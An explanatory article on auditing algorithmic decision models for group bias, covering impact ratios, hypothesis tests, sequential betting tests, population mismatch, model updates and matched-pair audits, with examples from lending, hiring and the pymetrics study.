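# Detecting algorithmic bias with statistical tests and model distillation

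## What a bias audit tests and what the auditor can see

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a scoring or decision model treats groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and White borrowers. A bias audit is an attempt to measure that difference. The models audited may estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, rank job applicants or help decide who gets a mortgage. Their owners usually keep the workings secret, so the auditor can see only the outputs. Such a model is called a black box, and auditors can study it with two kinds of methods. Statistical tests compare the model's outputs across groups of people, or across altered versions of the same person's data. Distillation trains a second, readable model to reproduce the outputs of the first, and the auditor studies the copy.

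### Three questions about one lender

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans, and 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply. Group membership is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which unequal treatment is restricted or suspect.

An audit can test whether groups receive different decisions by comparing their selection rates, meaning the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. If a model approves 680 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 560 of 1,000 from group B, the selection rates are 68% and 56%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold of the American "four-fifths rule". In 2023, US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for one common type of home loan, according to figures cited in *Hidden in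 the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

An audit can also test whether the model errs more often for one group. Suppose 800 of the applicants in A would repay and 600 of those in B, and that in both groups the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. This produces the approvals above (640 plus 40 in A, 480 plus 80 in B), so the error rates are identical even though the selection rates differ by 12 points. Any change that equalized the selection rates would make the error rates differ, as long as the decisions still carried some information about repayment. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) contains the general proof, which applies whenever groups repay at different rates.

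The conflict can be large in practice. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One model, constrained towards equal selection rates, selected men and women at rates only 0.4 percentage points apart. But among people who did earn more than $50,000, the share it correctly identified differed between the sexes by 32 percentage points.

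To test whether a decision about a person would change if only one attribute changed, the auditor submits a matched pair, two inputs that are identical except for that attribute. For example, *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model score an application for a $10,000 loan. The income of $50,000, the credit score of 680 and the clean payment record stay fixed, while words such as "White" or "Black" and "man" or "woman" vary.

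If the invented bank's model uses only income and payment history, and these differ between the groups, swapping the group label changes no applicant's decision and the 12-point gap remains. Conversely, a model might penalise group B in one kind of application and favour it in another, so that the overall approval rates are equal. Overall rates can also mislead about the direction of bias. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) cites the 1973 admissions at Berkeley, where the overall rates seemed to disfavour women while individual departments showed no bias or a bias towards women.

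### Why deleting race from the inputs is not enough

Withholding the protected attribute from a model often fails to prevent bias, because other inputs, called proxies, can carry the same information. Tramèr and colleagues describe how the office retailer Staples offered online discounts to customers who lived within about 20 miles of a rival's store. The pricing algorithm had no data on income, but poorer customers generally lived farther from such stores and so paid more. Real customer records would reveal this disparity, but an experiment with made-up customers who differed only in income would have missed it, because the price depended on location.

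A model trained without an attribute can still infer it from the remaining inputs, even if each is only a weak proxy. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female. One such clue is little help in predicting a person's sex, but the many clues in a whole browsing history can together predict it well. Removing the attribute can therefore leave the model computing essentially the same function as it would have with the attribute included.

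Agarwal and colleagues tested how a proxy for race affects language models. They gave four small open models real mortgage applications that never mentioned the applicant's race. Each application appeared twice, once with the minority share and relative income of its actual neighbourhood and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the New York applications when they included data from a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood, and 34.0% of the same applications when they included data from the White neighbourhood. The prompt stated the minority percentage outright, so the result is weak evidence about subtler cues.

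Bias can also enter through the labels, the recorded outcomes from which a model learns. Arrest records reflect where the police looked as well as who offended. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Someone also has to choose what counts as failing to repay. *Classification* analyses Federal Reserve data in which being 90 days late on a single account is enough. An auditor who counts errors against a biased label will be wrongly reassured by equal error rates.

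### Bias as a number, discrimination as a judgement

Bias here means a measured shift, such as 12 points in selection rates or a refusal that becomes an approval when one word changes. Discrimination is a legal or moral judgement about such a shift, and that judgement can change even when the measurement does not. For example, the US regulation on equal credit used to contain an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule of 22 April 2026 and declared that the underlying statute does not recognise this kind of liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig gave the effective date as 21 July 2026 and thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the Bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and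 Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

Equal hiring rates do not prove that a process is fair, either. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among those from the other. The carelessly chosen hires will then perform worse, giving their group a bad record.

### Three levels of access

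Which of these questions an auditor can answer depends on what the auditor can see.

Some auditors have only records of past decisions. These audit data contain people's features, the model's outputs and sometimes the real outcomes. COMPAS, for example, is a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica got its COMPAS data through a public records request to Broward County, not from the company that sells the score, according to *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018). With records, an auditor can compare selection rates, compare error rates if outcomes are included, search for disadvantaged subgroups, and train a model to imitate the recorded scores. The auditor cannot see from records what the model would have done with an altered application.

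An auditor with query access (what the literature usually means by "black-box access") can choose the inputs sent to the system. The auditor can then test matched pairs and rare kinds of applicant, test the system before it goes live, and train a copy of it on fresh outputs. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have this level of access, while a company's own teams may see everything.

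Access to internals means access to the model's weights and to its activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer. An auditor can then look for a representation of race inside the model, alter it and see whether the decision changes, or train the model further to see what behavior re-emerges. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and documentation, which can help an auditor trace a problem to its source.

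Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. Casper and colleagues argue that a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat query access as the minimum because the same training data or architecture can yield many different models, and only the finished model makes the decisions. They doubt that an audit of selection rates needs anything stronger.

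Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, put numbers on this. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained automated auditors to estimate each classifier's gap in average predictions between two groups. Showing the auditor more of the internals cut the average error of the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger auditing model cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 provided that the auditing model was reasonably large. The explanation is simple: the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain it. (The classifiers had five inputs each and synthetic data, which is a long way from a language model reading a mortgage file.)

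Access to a model's internals matters more when the concern is what someone could make the model do. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. They found no gap in approvals, but the model's internal representations of the two versions differed more from layer to layer. Amplifying that difference at certain middle layers reversed nearly all decisions in one direction and few in the other. An audit that only queried the model would have described its present decisions correctly without showing how easily someone could change them.

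### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Engineers trained a small, fast model, the student, to match the outputs of a large, slow one, the teacher, on unlabelled examples, instead of training it on the true answers. An auditor can treat a black-box model as the teacher and choose a student that people can read, such as one that adds up a separate contribution from each input. Tan and colleagues also compare such a student with a model trained on real outcomes. Recorded decisions are enough to train the student, so the auditor doesn't need to query the black-box model. How much the student reveals depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the teacher's outputs.

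### The statistical vocabulary

An auditor sees a sample of decisions, so a gap between groups can arise by chance. Suppose the auditor of the invented bank has 100 applications from each group, with 68 approvals in one and 56 in the other. The *null hypothesis*, the default claim being tested, is that the model approves both groups at the same underlying rate. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis were true. Here it is about 0.08, above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the auditor cannot call the gap statistically significant. With 680 and 560 approvals out of 1,000 each, the same gap in rates has a p-value below one in ten million.

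A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range for the size of the gap, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 100 applications per group, the interval runs from about −1 to 25 points, and with 1,000 per group, from about 8 to 16. The interval is usually more useful than the p-value, because a small p-value does not imply a large effect. For example, Agarwal and colleagues found one significant gap of 1.3 points (denial rates of 46.8% and 45.5%). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training make errors such as confusing significance with size.

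*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real gap. If the bank's true rates are 68% and 56%, a test on 100 applications per group has a power of only about 42%, and reaching the conventional 80% takes roughly 260 per group. Detecting a gap of 3 points with the same power takes about 3,900 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample required. The same calculation for a fixed sample size gives the audit's detection floor, the smallest gap it would reliably detect, which is about 19 points for 100 applications per group.

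Testing many hypotheses also raises the chance of a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues compared three minority groups with White neighbourhoods in five states, which makes 15 tests per model and prompt. If no gap existed anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 threshold would be 54%. A multiple-testing correction makes the threshold stricter. The *Bonferroni correction* divides it by the number of tests, here to 0.0033, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Agarwal and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/15, and accepts every result up to that rank. If four p-values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.008 and 0.012 and the other eleven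 were above 0.05, Bonferroni would accept only the smallest, while Benjamini–Hochberg would accept all four.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur connect this vocabulary with legal procedure. For example, an auditor might have to judge whether a model complies with a rule that permits a gap in selection rates of up to 5 percentage points. The null hypothesis corresponds to the legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it corresponds to the burden of proof. The permitted rate of false alarms, which they call the audit's tolerance, determines how strong that evidence must be. To calculate an error rate, the auditor must also make assumptions about where the data came from.

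The choice of null hypothesis can decide the outcome of an audit. With 100 applications per group, the interval of −1 to 25 points includes gaps both within and above the 5-point limit. This evidence is too weak to overturn either presumption, so the bank passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. With 1,000 applications per group, the whole interval lies above 5 points, and the bank fails under either presumption.

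An audit needs more evidence when the true gap is closer to the permitted one. Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran audits that stopped as soon as there was enough evidence, with a permitted gap of 5 points. The audits took 191 queries on average when the true gap was 17 points and 2,349 when it was 9 points. A quarter of the audits with a 9-point gap ended without a verdict.

The presumption also affects what companies are willing to disclose. The rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, require enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not name a null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that significance applies only to rejecting a null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules require. An employer presumed compliant also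 has good reason to disclose as little data as possible.

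## Comparing selection rates between groups

The simplest bias audit compares selection rates, using only each person's group and the model's decision about them. US federal guidelines on hiring have relied on this comparison since 1978, and New York City's Local Law 144 applies it to automated hiring tools.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

Suppose a screening tool for job A selects 450 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 White applicants. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

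impact ratio = *s*_B / *s*_W = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, the term in US employment law for a selection procedure whose results disadvantage a group. The ratio takes no account of the number of applicants, so auditors also check whether chance could explain the gap. The usual check is the pooled two-proportion *z*-test. Its null hypothesis is that the tool selects both groups at a single shared rate, *s*, which the auditor estimates by pooling all *n*_B + *n*_W applicants:

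*s* = (*s*_B*n*_B + *s*_W*n*_W) / (*n*_B + *n*_W) = 1,050 / 2,000 = 0.525

The auditor then divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

*z* = (*s*_W − *s*_B) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*_B + 1/*n*_W)] = 0.15 / 0.0223 ≈ 6.7

A *z* of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the customary threshold, and job A is far past it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has looked for both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026).

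The *z*-test and the ratio of selection rates each cover a weakness of the other. With 100,000 applicants per group, selection rates of 57% and 58% give a *z* of 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98. With few applicants, the ratio can vary widely by chance. If each group had 40 applicants and a true selection rate of 52.5%, the lower observed rate would be less than four-fifths of the higher one almost 30% of the time.

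Small samples can also hide a real gap. If job A had only 40 applicants per group, with 18 and 24 selected, the rates and the ratio would be the same as before, but *z* would fall to 1.3 (p ≈ 0.18). The same rates become significant at about 86 applicants per group, and 80% power requires about 173 per group.

### The four-fifths rule in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the main federal statute on job discrimination. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.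 On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Title VII itself still provides for disparate-impact liability. The EEOC had said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

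The ratio can therefore still be used as a measurement, though it has lost much of its federal backing. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that New York City's Local Law 144 was still in force in August 2026. The law covers promotion as well as hiring and requires employers to publish information about each yearly audit. Penalties run up to $1,500 per instance, according to Cen and Alur.

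The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews (summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers also have some discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool.

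### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose the vendor of the tool for job A also screens applicants for job B, where the pattern runs slightly the other way.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Job B | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 566 of 1,000 (56.6%) | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| Both jobs | 1,050 of 2,000 (52.5%) | 1,166 of 2,000 (58.3%) | 0.90 | 3.7 |

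An auditor who pools the two jobs finds a ratio of 0.90, above 0.8, and reports no adverse impact. The pooled gap is still statistically significant, but it is less than half the gap at job A, and the tool's treatment of other people at job B does not help Black applicants to job A.

Pooling can even reverse the direction of a disparity, which is called Simpson's paradox. In a hypothetical example, job C selects 72% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants, and job D selects 32% and 30%. Black applicants do slightly better at both. But if 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply to job D, which is harder to get, and 800 of 1,000 White applicants apply to job C, the pooled rates are 40% for Black applicants and 62% for White applicants. The Berkeley admissions data show this pattern. An auditor who saw only the pooled ratio of 0.65 would look for a bias in the decisions that does not exist,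 although the difference in where each group applies may itself deserve attention.

The 1978 employment guidelines call for separate results for each job. By contrast, the official guidance for Local Law 144 describes a vendor that gives an auditor historical data "collected from multiple employers", and the worked example appears to merge all of it, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

### The pymetrics study

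Bommasani and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using records from December 2018 to December 2022, provided by the hiring-software company pymetrics. The company could not edit or veto their research. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of people picked at random from its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as "recommend" and the rest as "do not recommend". Positions received 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to consider anyone in the "do not recommend" group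 further.

Across all positions and employers combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 of the highest, so no group falls below the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had reached the same conclusion in a 2023 analysis that also combined all positions and employers.

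Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio and ran the *z*-test separately for each position in which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, first without correcting for multiple tests and then using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
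|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The corrected column is the better estimate of how common the problem is across the vendor's models, since hundreds of uncorrected tests will produce some false alarms. The uncorrected results may matter just as much to an individual employer, because a regulator can investigate a single position. In both columns, the comparison group is whichever group did best in that position. In a small sample that is partly luck, so a significant gap is somewhat more likely than the 1.96 threshold implies.

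The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all that Black applicants submitted, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. (The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants rather than applications.) If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

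Grouping positions by broad type of occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. The ratio fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs, a category with ten or fewer tested positions for each group. In sales jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.94, yet 5 of the 64 positions showed adverse impact before correction.

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Some chose not to answer, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not try to guess the missing values. They expect their totals to be too low, because they could not count affected applicants with no recorded race or test positions where fewer than 30 people gave their race. That is convincing for the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if, for example, Black applicants who report their race tend to score differently from those who do not.

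The ratio does not explain why a gap appeared even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The models learned from current employees, so they may have favoured a style of play more common in one group. Applicants may also have differed from the people on whom pymetrics checked its models.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted job performance. So they could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well, which matters in a Title VII case. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make a procedure illegal. The researchers also did not see whom the employers hired. A tool that reads résumés may behave differently from one that scores games.

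An impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than expected if each model's decisions were independent of the others'. In a simulation where people applied to more positions similar to those they had chosen, it took 25 applications, instead of the 10 that independence would imply, to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%. A vendor could satisfy the four-fifths rule for every position and still reject more people everywhere than independent decisions would.

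### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

The pymetrics study excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. A fixed threshold would have been unreliable for those positions. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that such a threshold produces false alarms in small groups and can miss real but modest disparities in large ones. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose SAFT, a procedure that uses different methods depending on the amount of data.

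SAFT compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else, using the numbers of people selected and not selected inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test. Like the *z*-test, this test divides the gap between the rates by a standard error, but it does not assume that the two groups share one rate. For job A, with 1,000 applicants per group, the resulting 95% interval for the gap is about 11 to 19 percentage points.

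If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which starts from a prior belief about the rates and updates it with the data:

1. Start with a flat prior, which treats all possible divisions of people among the four categories as equally plausible. In practice this means adding one imaginary person to each count.
2. Combine the prior with the real counts. The result is a probability distribution over the true shares in the four categories (a Dirichlet distribution).
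3. Draw many sets of shares from that distribution and calculate the gap in selection rates for each.
4. Take the middle 95% of those gaps, called the credible interval. If it excludes zero, report a disparity.

Job A with 40 applicants per group has counts of 18, 22, 24 and 16, so the Bayesian test applies. The interval for the difference in selection rates runs from about 35 percentage points against Black applicants to 7 points in their favour. It includes zero, so the auditor reports no significant disparity, but with only 80 applicants the interval is too wide to rule out a large one.

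Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how group size limits what the test can detect. If the model rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 members of a group of 10 for the result to be significant. If it rejects 50% overall, it must reject at least 9 of the 10. If it rejects 90%, no group smaller than 35 can show a significant disadvantage, even if every member is rejected. Small groups are therefore hardest to audit in hiring for competitive jobs, where most applicants fail. Dividing people by several attributes at once, such as race, sex and age, makes the problem worse because each group becomes smaller.

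The flat prior can mislead in such cases. Suppose a tool selects 5% of all applicants and none of the 10 applicants from a small group. Adding one imaginary selection and one imaginary rejection gives that group an estimated selection rate of 1 in 12, or 8.3%, which is higher than the overall rate. SAFT lets auditors use a prior built from past results instead, but with so few people the estimate still depends heavily on the choice of prior.

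### Tests for decisions that keep arriving

The *z*-test and SAFT both assume that the auditor collects one sample and tests it once. But hiring tools and credit models make decisions every day, so someone monitoring them will want to test more than once. With these tests, each extra look raises the chance of a false positive. An auditor who tests every new batch at the 0.05 level and stops at the first significant result will, given enough batches, almost certainly conclude that a fair model is biased.

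*Auditing Fairness by Betting*, by Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, avoids this by having an imaginary gambler bet that the model is unfair. If the model is fair, the gambler cannot make money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of unfairness. The auditor can check the fortune at any time.

The gambler begins with wealth *K*₀ = 1. In each round *t* the auditor observes one decision about a White applicant, *W*ₜ, and one about a Black applicant, *B*ₜ, where 1 means selected and 0 means rejected. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a stake λₜ using only past rounds. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours White applicants, and a negative one is a bet on the opposite. The wealth then changes as follows:

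*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(*W*ₜ − *B*ₜ)]

With the stake fixed at 0.3, four rounds might go like this:

| Round | White applicant | Black applicant | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selected | rejected | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 2 | selected | selected | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 3 | rejected | selected | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 4 | selected | rejected | 1.3 | 1.18 |

If the model selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the gambler's wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the auditor declares the model unfair only when the wealth reaches 20. Because the bound covers all rounds together, the auditor can check the wealth after every decision and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold.

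With job A's true rates of 60% and 45%, a stake of 0.3 makes the wealth grow by about 2.2% in a typical round, so the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 134 rounds. An auditor does not know the rates in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and use an algorithm, Online Newton Step, to adjust it between −0.5 and 0.5 as evidence accumulates. Learning the right stake takes some extra rounds. The expected number of rounds is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the true gap, so halving the gap somewhat more than quadruples this bound.

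Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with permutation tests on data about credit defaults, US incomes and health insurance. Permutation tests assess a gap by randomly reshuffling the group labels many times. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only at settings where it flagged a fair model as biased more than half the time. Making the threshold stricter with each batch controlled the false alarms but slowed detection. For a given rate of false alarms, betting was almost always the fastest.

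The auditor can also allow a tolerance, such as a gap of up to 5 points. The gambler then splits the initial wealth between two games, one for each direction of bias, and wins only when the gap exceeds the tolerance. If the audit overrepresents some kinds of people, the auditor can reweight the decisions, provided they know the sampling probabilities and have a reasonable estimate of the true population.

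The method can also detect changes over time. In one experiment, the researchers used a fair model for 400 rounds and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test detected the change and kept false alarms within its stated limit, while the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its own. Detection is guaranteed only if the gap persists. A bias that disappears after a few weeks may never raise the wealth to 20. Low wealth also does not prove that the model is fair, since the gambler may need more rounds.

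### Auditing the wrong applicants

All these tests estimate selection rates for the people in the audit data. A selection rate depends on both the model and who applies, so the same model can pass a test with one set of applicants and fail it with another.

Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants with a degree and 30% of those without, and ignores everything else. At a company where 60% of both Black and White applicants have degrees, it selects 60% of each group, and the impact ratio is 1. If an auditor tests the tool on a population where 60% of White people but only 30% of Black people have degrees, it selects 60% of White people and 45% of Black people, and the ratio is 0.75. More data from that population would make the auditor more confident in the 0.75 without bringing it closer to the company's ratio of 1.

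In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) measured the error that comes from auditing a model with data from a different population. They trained a model on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Among Californians, the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.01. They then audited the same model with data from each of the other states, as an outsider without access to Californian data might. The estimated gap was wrong by 0.13 on average. With data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model was unfair.

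Their threshold for unfairness was a gap of 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which they took to be equivalent to the four-fifths rule. It is more lenient than the rule, because a gap of 20 points equals a ratio of 0.8 only if the most selected group has a selection rate of 100%. Job A, with a gap of 15 points, would pass their threshold. A stricter threshold would have produced wrong verdicts in more states.

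Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also proved that the error can be as large as the *total variation distance* between the two populations. This is the largest possible difference between the shares of each population that fall into a single category, however the auditor defines it. If the distance is 0.1, the estimated gap can be wrong by 10 percentage points. Many mismatches will cause smaller errors because they involve characteristics that the model does not use, but an auditor who cannot see inside the model does not know which characteristics those are.

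The proposed remedy, P2NIA, has the company supply the data. The auditor specifies the protected attribute and the number of records required. The company runs its model on its own customers' records, then protects the customers' privacy in one of two ways. It can randomly alter some entries at a known rate, which the auditor can correct for when calculating the overall gap. Or it can train a generator that produces artificial records with the same relationships between group, outcome and decision. The auditor calculates the gap from the released records without querying the model.

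This solves the problem of the wrong population only if the company is honest. A company that chooses the records, runs the model and generates the data could make a biased model look fair, and the auditor would have no independent decisions to compare the release with. Vendor audits under Local Law 144 have a milder version of the same problem. If the vendor pools applicants from many employers, the published ratio describes a mix of applicants that no single employer sees.

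### What an old audit says about a new model

An audit's result applies to the version of the model that made the decisions. Thorough audits can take months, and the company may retrain or replace its model in the meantime. If nothing limits how the new version may differ, the auditor can't conclude anything certain about it from the old result.

One solution is to forbid the company from changing any decision on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, consider this too restrictive. In earlier work that took this approach, the audited cases were numerous and varied enough to reconstruct the model, so keeping those decisions meant keeping essentially the whole model.

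Under one proposal, the company declares in advance what kinds of model it might switch to, such as random forests of a certain design. The auditor uses the current model's decisions to estimate its gap in selection rates between groups, then looks for models of the declared kind with the same gap. The auditor has to find one such model in *weak* auditing and all of them in *strong* auditing. After a strong audit, the company may switch to any of the models found.

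The number of decisions needed for weak auditing depends much more on the required precision than on the number of candidate models. For a finite set of candidates *F*, it is on the order of (18/ε²) log(8|*F*|/δ), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. With δ at 0.05, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases the number of decisions needed by about half, while halving the permitted error quadruples it. If models in the declared class can fit any pattern of decisions on arbitrarily many cases, no amount of data is enough.

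Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS data and student performance records. The original model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the inputs, and the possible replacements were neural networks or random forests. Since the set of all possible replacements was too large to search, they drew a finite sample of models from it. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on the student data.

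An update can preserve the gap while changing which applicants are selected or which group is disadvantaged. The new tool for job A could select 45% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, as before, but choose 450 entirely different Black applicants. Ajarra and Basu also define the gap without regard to its direction, so a replacement that disadvantaged White applicants by 15 points would count as preserving the result. An auditor with query access can check for both changes by submitting the old audit cases to the new model and comparing each decision with the old one. An auditor who has only records must wait until the new model has made enough decisions and then test again.

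## Changing one attribute while keeping the rest fixed

A gap in selection rates can come from the model or from differences between the people who apply. Matched pairs rule out the second explanation because both versions of an applicant have the same qualifications. If one version systematically gets better results from the model, the altered attribute is the cause. The test therefore comes close to measuring *disparate treatment*, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Title VII prohibits disparate treatment regardless of any change to the four-fifths rule.

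### From fictitious résumés to prompts

Economists developed the method to study human employers. Researchers who compare real Black and White workers usually know less about them than the employers did, so a gap in hiring might reflect something only the employers saw. Some early studies instead sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and knowing the purpose of a study may change how they behave.

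In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) used invented résumés instead of actors, a design known as a correspondence audit. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés to more than 1,300 job advertisers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and half an African-American-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African-American-sounding names about one for every 15. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did.

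The result depends on employers reading the names as intended. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for names that were much more common in one racial group among babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but not to many respondents.

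*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment that sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, usually four pairs per vacancy. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Averaging over many decision-makers can therefore hide biases in opposite directions, much as pooling jobs can.

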